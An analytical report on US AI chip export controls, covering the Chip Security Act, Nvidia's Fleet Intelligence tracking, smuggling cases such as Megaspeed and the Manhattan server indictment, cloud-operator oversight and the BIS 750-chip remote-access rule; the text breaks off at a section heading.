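Support for the bill crosses party lines. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that timed signals can confirm a chip's location without revealing what the owner computes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. Some supporters, such as the location-verification company GeoComply, have a commercial interest.

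Chip companies oppose the Chip Security Act, partly because they say its requirements may be unworkable. Their trade associations also worry about losing foreign customers. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI writes that allies increasingly distrust American products without good reason, and that the bill would push buyers toward alternatives. ITI objects especially to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is doing as well as where it is. These checks would be the most useful part of the bill for a government interested in AI training, and probably the hardest for a foreign bank or hospital to accept.

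The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that the new mechanism could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit, and that smugglers can easily fake the locations that equipment reports for itself. Timed signals are harder to fake unless someone extracts the chip's key.

The bill's sponsors have also considered a slower route. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead Republican sponsor in the House, filed an amendment to a defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). It would have the Commerce Department first identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs, develop incentives for industry to adopt them, and recommend a feasible set. This would address the complaint that nobody has tested the technology at scale, but designers would keep selling chips without it in the meantime.

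A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, increased pressure on Congress in November to keep the act in the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators circulated revised wording and that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. As of 11 November, the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

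On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65 percent chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing. He did not give odds for this measure. If negotiators drop it, sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets on 3 January, when it will probably get a friendlier reception. According to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), Jeffries is due to become speaker, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants stricter chip controls, is due to chair the committee that approves export control bills.

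### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started to require some of its customers to use Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in December 2025 that lets data centre operators monitor their GPUs. The operator installs an open-source program on its servers, which sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the software also confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It can estimate a location from the time that messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as ordinary internet location services, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

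At first, operators could choose whether to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

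Nvidia, a single designer, is binding many operators by contract without needing a new law. Foreign companies will probably accept the condition because they depend on its GPUs. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He objected instead to the government's new export rule, which he feared would slow honest customers and vilify a whole region.

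The tool still covers only a small part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reports more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Huang said the company had sold outside China up to October 2025. Sales since then would lower the share further. The new requirement will raise the number of GPUs covered, but it leaves out American cloud companies and any foreign buyer that is not a neocloud. Nvidia has not announced a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that refuse.

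An operator who sent GPUs to China could choose not to install the program there. The GPUs would disappear from the reports, and Nvidia would have to notice and ask where they had gone. The contract also doesn't bind the GPU's next owner. Firmware that checked in wherever the chip ran would be harder to avoid.

A neocloud that dislikes the condition in Nvidia's contracts can buy from AMD instead. Nvidia then loses a sale and the regulator cannot track the chips, so both have a reason to prefer a law that applies to every chip designer.

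## Server builders, switch vendors and the resale of chips

Nvidia's contracts bind only the companies it deals with, and most of its chips pass through several other companies before anyone uses them. In most of the known smuggling cases, the chips were diverted after a server builder had finished with them.

### Who builds the servers

A server builder usually receives a board with the accelerators already mounted, adds the other parts and runs the machine under load to find faults. Contract builders such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, do this to order, often for hyperscalers. Dell, Supermicro, HPE and Lenovo sell servers under their own names and have contract builders make many of them. Distributors and resellers serve buyers who are too small or too far away to order directly.

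Market shares at this layer are easy to misread because one machine can be counted twice, as a contract builder's output and as a brand's sale. If contract builders assemble 80 of every 100 AI servers and brands sell 45, at least 25 servers are in both figures. For a tracking rule, the regulator should count each machine under the firm that gives it its serial number, since only one firm does that.

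Buyers can change builders easily. Shilov, in *HPE lands $1 billion AI server order from Elon Musk*, reports that HPE beat Dell and Supermicro to a contract with the social network X in late 2024. X had earlier bought from Supermicro, MiTAC and Wiwynn, and Musk's AI company xAI hired Dell to build a supercomputer with 100,000 H100s. Two companies with the same owner have used five builders, so a refusal by one would have had little effect. Gigabyte of Taiwan and Aivres of California bring the number of builders mentioned so far to eleven, and there are many smaller ones.

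The number of firms rises again at resale. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents from November 2023 to February 2024 and found ten institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that had acquired restricted Nvidia chips. The chips were in servers from three makers (Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte), but eleven little-known retailers had sold them, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. Reuters could not tell whether the retailers were selling stock from before the ban.

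### Whether racks reduce the number of builders

Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are harder to build than single servers because they can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and need liquid cooling. Building them also ties up a lot of money. Aivres sold 32 Blackwell racks for about $100 million, or $3.1 million each, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. At that price, a builder that ships 300 racks a month and waits two months for payment is owed almost $1.9 billion.

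These costs probably push production towards the largest builders, but smaller ones have not dropped out. Neither Aivres nor Gigabyte is among the biggest names in the business, and Gigabyte has built racks of the later Blackwell Ultra generation. Nvidia also designed the next generation, Vera Rubin, for the same open rack layout (Computer Weekly, *Nvidia scores Meta and Oracle for networking fabric*, 2025), so builders can reuse much of what they have learned. A rule might therefore cover 80 percent of racks by binding fewer builders than before, but covering 99 percent would still mean binding many.

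Racks are easier for inspectors to track than individual servers because they are larger and there are fewer of them. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs consists of either 12,500 eight-GPU servers or about 1,400 racks.

### Switch vendors as a second route

Someone who buys accelerators from twenty small resellers still needs switches to connect them, so switch vendors could notice a cluster that no single chip seller knows about.

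The number of switches gives a rough idea of a cluster's size. In a common design with three layers of switches, N accelerators can all exchange data at full speed if the network has about

5N / k

switches, where k is the number of ports on each. With 64-port switches, a cluster of 20,000 accelerators needs about 1,560. A government could require vendors to check who is placing such an order, and to report the site and the number of ports. It could then compare the ports with the accelerators that chip sellers had declared for that site.

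Nvidia sells switches for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and for Ethernet, the standard in most data centres. Broadcom makes switch chips, which Arista and others build into finished switches, and Cisco sells both chips and switches. Some large buyers do part of the work themselves. Meta is putting Nvidia's Ethernet technology into a switch called Minipack3N and running it with Meta's own software, according to Computer Weekly. A reporting duty on Nvidia would cover those parts but reveal little about how Meta connects them.

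Requiring switch vendors to refuse suspicious buyers would achieve little, because Ethernet is an open standard. Chinese companies such as Huawei and H3C also make Ethernet switches, and ordinary data centres buy such switches in large numbers for work unrelated to AI. Nvidia claims that its Spectrum-X is the only Ethernet technology proven to sustain 95 percent of its nominal speed in very large GPU clusters. Suppose that is true, and that a refused buyer has to use a plain network that sustains 60 percent. If training spends a fifth of its time on communication, that part takes 1.58 times as long and the whole job takes about 12 percent longer. The buyer could make up for this with somewhat more accelerators. Even if communication took half the time, the job would take only 29 percent longer.

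A reporting duty would lose less, since an honest company has no reason to avoid it. But a buyer who wants to hide can split the order among vendors or build a slower network with fewer switches. I would treat switch reports as a check on chip records, not as a separate control.

### The Manhattan server case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*).

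One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors have not named the manufacturer, though Reuters reports that it is widely believed to be Super Micro. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the company is not a defendant and says the indictment did not affect its business operations.

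Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. The court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the Chinese company Alibaba as the final recipient, but Alibaba denies this. The article also reports nine further indictments in Taiwan over newer Nvidia GPUs, and the arrest in California of another technology executive in connection with $300 million worth of servers.

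If the charges are true, controls failed first inside the manufacturer, where people with influence over sales were working for the smugglers. As at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary, the people who should have checked the customer wanted the sale. The second failure was at the buyer in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia, the manufacturer or an export official could have asked the buyer where it meant to put the machines and asked to see its power contract. At a server price of $33,000 to $43,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion buys roughly 58,000 to 76,000 GPUs. (The lower price is an eighth of a $264,000 server, and the higher one comes from the sale of the 32 racks.) At the power draw of an H100 server, those GPUs would need between 70 and 100 megawatts before cooling, and their buyer should have a contract for that much power.

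In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. The indictment alleges that the servers had already gone to China and that Sun made false statements to the officer. The visit came more than six months after the alleged shipments in spring 2025. Location checks that require a response from the chips themselves would have been harder to pass without the chips there.

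### Two smaller routes

The first American conviction for diverting AI chips involved a sale inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

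Export law did not require a licence for the sale from North Carolina to Texas, but the supplier could have checked its customer. The company had been inactive from 2014 until the month the purchases began, and it operated from an empty office. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to a US attorney, the company had virtually no assets and more than $50 million for the scheme came from companies and people with ties to China. The banks that handled those transfers could also have questioned them. A rule requiring suppliers to report large domestic sales would have given the government a reason to investigate before the chips left the country.

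The 32 racks that Aivres sold took a different route, which may have been legal. The Wall Street Journal traced them from Nvidia to Aivres and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had signed up a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, as a client. PC Gamer relays a claim that the servers reached China, but it also reports lawyers' opinion that the arrangement complied with the rules. Shipping Blackwell chips to China without a licence would have broken those rules, but the lawyers' opinion makes sense if the servers stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech rented them.

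The parties to this sale may not have broken any rules, but Nvidia could see that the Chinese company Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 and added six subsidiaries in March 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia's best chips. After the Megaspeed affair, which involved another buyer from Aivres, Nvidia said it was completing its checks on the company and did not plan to sell to it.

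### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore. 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set it up in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia made Megaspeed an approved partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

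Megaspeed has been accused of renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which many lawyers thought lawful until the export rule of November 2026. It has also been accused, often at the same time, of sending the chips themselves to China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

The published records are most detailed on renting. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters obtained 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total (the title gives the amount in Singapore dollars). That total includes customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as hardware, so it is not the value of the hardware Megaspeed bought. About $300 million of it consists of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s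 US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

The largest transactions involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry is a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a 72-GPU rack. If all of these systems were racks and the two entries don't overlap, Apex was securing the use of about 76,000 GPUs. The documents do not identify who would use them and contain no evidence that hardware went to China.

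Bloomberg has found restricted hardware in China at a data centre whose investors have ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. A Shanghai company, Shuoyao, offered a Blackwell Ultra rack at the site as collateral for a bank loan in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and says that it obeys US export controls and that Huang left in August 2025.

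The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales, and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the next month. The department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after news of Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang had made the case a political scandal. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing. Criminal investigations by the Justice Department and in Singapore continue.

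The listing may also not cover most of Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

Nvidia was the company best placed to notice a problem, but four days is little time to examine a new company that would go on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia later inspected Megaspeed's data centres, and in late October 2026 Huang said it had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed had deployed, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Five weeks later he told the Senate that Megaspeed had apparently not wanted Nvidia to look into all the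 boxes, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true, because a count of installed GPUs leaves out machines still in boxes. Huang also said servers often stay boxed for weeks or months, so unopened boxes alone are weak evidence of a problem.

Nvidia's decision to put Megaspeed on a no-sell list became public on 16 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia made it. During that time, a server builder with Nvidia chips already in stock could have kept supplying Megaspeed in good faith, unless Nvidia had warned it. A duty to tell the government and other sellers about such a refusal would close that gap, though a wrongly suspected customer would lose every supplier at once.

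### Whether diversion is negligible or large

Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In 2024 a spokesperson called the sales in the Chinese tenders "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide" and said they did not show that any partner had broken the rules. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026), he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled and that there were "sources of leakages" along the supply chain. He still maintains that Nvidia did not knowingly divert anything and that he has seen no proof against Megaspeed. Bloomberg reports that US officials believe the illegal trade is worth billions of dollars.

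Estimates of the number of chips rest on quite different evidence. The table converts dollar amounts at the same $33,000 to $43,000 per GPU as before, which is only a rough guide:

| Amount | Basis | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips known or thought to be in China | US officials' estimate, July 2025 | about 25,000 |
| $510 million | Prosecutors' minimum for a few weeks in spring 2025 | 12,000–15,000 |
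| $2.5 billion | Everything the Southeast Asian company in that case bought | 58,000–76,000 |
| Planned data centres in western China | Bloomberg's review of investment approvals, tenders and company filings | about 115,000 |

The officials' estimate and the data centre plans come from RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The plans are an upper limit on what those companies hoped to install, and people familiar with the American investigations doubted that any network could smuggle so many chips. The officials' estimate looks low beside the later indictment, in which a few weeks of one alleged scheme account for about half that number. The officials may already have counted that scheme, since investigators can know about a case long before they charge anyone. Prosecutions also leave out undetected smuggling.

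Even the higher figures are a small share of sales. Of the 7 million GPUs that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China, 25,000 are 0.4 percent and 76,000 would be 1.1 percent. But 76,000 H100s have about as much computing power as Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger. Nvidia can fairly call a loss of 1 percent negligible for its business, but it matters to a government trying to keep large clusters out of China, because the lost chips go to the buyers it wants to stop.

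Nvidia says smuggled servers are worth less because they get no official support, repairs or software updates, as Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. This lowers their value, but probably not by much. If 5 percent of unsupported GPUs broke down each year and nobody repaired them, 86 percent would still work after three years. A Chinese bank was willing to lend against one of these racks, which suggests it expected the rack to keep its value for some time.

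A regulator could get a better estimate by sampling server builders' sales records, without having to find smuggled chips in China. Bloomberg put the Shanghai rack's serial number into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built it, but Gigabyte declined to name the buyer, citing company policy. A regulator with the power to demand that answer could draw 500 racks at random from the builders' records and require each current owner to prove possession. If 10 racks were missing, the loss rate would be about 2 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 3.2 percent. Applied to 7 million GPUs, that would mean between 55,000 and 225,000 were missing. This range is wide, but a larger sample would narrow it. Some missing racks would have innocent explanations such as poor record-keeping, but the sample would also include diversion that no prosecutor had heard of.

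## Cloud operators, large and small

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a government could reach most of it through very few data-centre operators. The rest belongs to a long and changing list of smaller firms.

### Who owns the computing power

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which nearly 4 million are its own TPUs. There are also estimates for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, and for xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. Dividing those two by a world total of 15 to 20 million gives these rough shares:

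| Owner | Share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 46% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 4–6% |
| xAI | 3–4% |
| Everyone else | about 15–17% |

A rule on the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, all of them American, would therefore cover about 80 percent of the total. It would not cover the owners in the last row, who hold between 2 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, was using at the time.

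Epoch AI works back from sales to estimate who owns the chips. For example, analysts attributed about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88 percent of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales was 0.19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21 percent. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

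(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at one half and d between 5 and 10 percent, this adds 3 to 6 percent to Microsoft's count. Epoch AI then checks that the hyperscalers' shares add up to what Nvidia has disclosed, and compares them with the companies' investment spending.

The estimates for 2025 are less certain than those for 2024. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Nvidia also books a sale when it delivers to a server builder, so the count includes chips that had not yet reached a data centre. Epoch AI does not track where the chips are. It usually assigns a data centre to one company even if outside investors own part of it, and its figure for China leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

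The hyperscalers' share may not have risen much since December 2025. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. AI developers have also begun to buy chips themselves. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. All earlier TPUs count as Google's.

Cloud revenue gives a different ranking. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have 63 percent of it, and Akimitsu's index for this layer is based on that figure. Meta is one of the five largest owners of accelerators but has no cloud revenue, because it has no cloud business. A law that applied only to companies selling cloud services would not cover any of Meta's accelerators.

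### The neoclouds

CoreWeave is by far the largest of at least dozens of neoclouds. It had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, 250,000 two years later, and about 520,000 at the end of 2025, including some it had bought but not yet installed. The 2025 fleet was equivalent to about 852,000 H100s in computing power. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing power, those 15 averaged fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each.

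Together they would then hold at most about two-fifths of the computing power in the table's last row. The rest must belong to even smaller neoclouds, firms in Asia and elsewhere, and companies that run their own machines, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025. A regulator who wanted 95 percent coverage would first have to find these owners.

Neoclouds depend heavily on outside money. CoreWeave had $5.1 billion of revenue in 2025 and planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, six to seven times as much. Data-centre owners can borrow against their chips, and Nvidia invests directly in some neoclouds because it does not want a few hyperscalers to dominate the market. Lenders that hold GPUs as collateral have reason to track where they are, so their records could be useful to a regulator. But debt will also make it harder for an operator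 with idle chips to turn away a suspicious tenant.

Neoclouds are harder to locate. One clue is "sovereign AI", Nvidia's marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. Many of these companies are probably neoclouds. The projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main countries.

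Small operators also matter because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025. That is roughly 130,000 to 700,000 Blackwell GPUs, well above the numbers from prosecutions. The estimate assumes that hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI diverted nothing, and Epoch AI thinks most of the chips went through server builders or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Megaspeed, the best-known company accused of such diversion, denies wrongdoing. If the estimate is right, from a tenth to more than half of the computing power in the table's last row may be in China.

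### Operators as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments make cloud operators intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, because operators know their customers and can cut off access at once. Operators would protect their customers' models from theft, keep records of large-scale use, verify what customers tell regulators, and deny service to those who break the rules. Other industries already have similar duties. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments, and airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them.

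An operator can estimate the size of a training run from figures it already has:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × seconds × utilisation

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A customer who trains a model on 50,000 rented H100s for 90 days, using 40 percent of their capacity, performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A cloud operator could have told the government that this customer should have filed a report.

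Operators may also be able to tell training from other uses by looking at billing and network records. But Heim and colleagues point out that operators could not check which data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more research.

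American law is still far from the banking model. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so an operator could stay silent to keep a profitable tenant.

### What an intermediary would miss

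A developer could split the training run described above by training on 50,000 chips at one operator for 45 days, then copying the half-trained model to a second operator and continuing there. Each operator would count about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. The two sites would not need a fast connection, because the model moves only once. To catch this, operators would have to send their records to one authority and identify customers in the same way. Training at two operators at the same time is harder, because the machines must constantly exchange data, but a developer can easily run a finished model at many operators.

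Operators also rent from each other. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, so a neocloud may know only that its tenant is Microsoft.

Some developers own their data centres and have no outside operator to watch them. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, which rely mainly on their parent companies' machines, accounted for 52 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, accounted for the rest. These estimates are uncertain, but in-house use is clearly too large to exempt. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to it, so that a company could not escape them by calling its use internal. Google would then be reporting on itself, and a government would need its own inspectors to check the reports.

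Customers are most likely to object because of privacy. A competitor or a foreign government can tell from a record of computing use when a company is preparing a new model. The proposal covers only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so it would not affect most customers. Even so, Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. They also expect AI work to move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments take part.

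### The 750-chip threshold

The export rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 makes some of these customer checks compulsory, for the narrower purpose of limiting Chinese access. It requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre when companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in certain places can use more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) there. The places are Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

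TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated the same figure. That is the computing power of between four and five of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much at the end of 2025, so the limit is far below what a company would need to train a leading model.

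An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share workloads over a network. A large operator's sites are often linked in this way, but those of twenty unrelated neoclouds are not, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each, 14,000 in total, without any of the neoclouds needing a licence. If the company connected the chips for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but an individual operator may not know what its tenant is doing elsewhere. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) observes that operators now have to understand shared machines, moving workloads and intermediaries as well as customers' names.

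The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese one, the capacity counts, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Data centres can also need a licence if they start serving such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if the exporter files a report. This exception does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. An operator would struggle to confirm that a tenant stays within the exception, since the same chips can do both kinds of work.

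Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the listed places have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future exports. BIS has not defined "significant volume", though A&O Shearman expects it to include anything above 12 million TPP. The threat will matter more to a hyperscaler, which needs every new generation of chips, than to a small operator that plans to keep renting out the chips it has.

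BIS had already claimed some power over foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 it confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In the November rule, BIS added that this requirement had always covered chips for a data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that did not comply to come forward. Nvidia similarly says it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

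### Five countries and one exemption

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips, and the Commerce Department can add countries to the list. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. The monthly reports on exempt shipments list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only approved companies, but BIS presumes it will grant the licence.

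Microsoft and a Malaysian neocloud could therefore order the same servers for neighbouring buildings and face different rules. Microsoft's supplier can ship and report afterwards, while the neocloud's supplier has to wait for an official to decide. At $3 per GPU-hour and 80 percent occupancy, a four-month wait for 1,000 Blackwell GPUs would cost the neocloud about $7 million in rental income. BIS judges applications partly on the destination country's export controls, which the neocloud cannot change. Nvidia will also require foreign neoclouds to run its Fleet Intelligence software.

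All five hyperscalers benefit from the exemption, but it depends on nationality, not size or good conduct. CoreWeave qualifies, while a large, careful operator based in Singapore does not. A tiny Texas company with an empty office, like the one at the centre of the first American conviction for diverting AI chips, might also qualify. The government gets useful reports in return, but they cover only new shipments to five countries. They don't cover chips that American operators install in Texas or France, or tenants anywhere.

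The exemption does not excuse American operators from the 12-million limit. If Microsoft's Malaysian site rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, further shipments of chips to the site would need a licence, unless the recommender exception applied. The rule would affect Oracle in particular, since ByteDance has been one of its AI cloud customers.

Host governments can gather information that Washington cannot. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The requirement would apply to both American and Malaysian operators. Comparing GPU numbers with electricity use would make missing machines easier to spot.

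### The approved operators of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had planned to treat large operators differently. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with several exceptions, and sorted countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how a data-centre operator could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it build in specified places without a new licence for each shipment. Approved operators would have had to meet security requirements from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also had an exception for small amounts of computing power, and it set quotas on imports by other buyers in many countries.

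That system would have given the government more influence over hyperscalers than the present exemption does, because the government could have revoked the status of an operator that broke the security conditions. The present exemption depends on nationality, which an American company keeps whatever it does. Well-run foreign operators could also have applied. But small firms would have had to compete for what was left of a national quota, and vetting operators takes officials and time.

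SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the rule would affect a vast range of mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many operators would have qualified or whether the security conditions would have worked.

### The Remote Access Security Act

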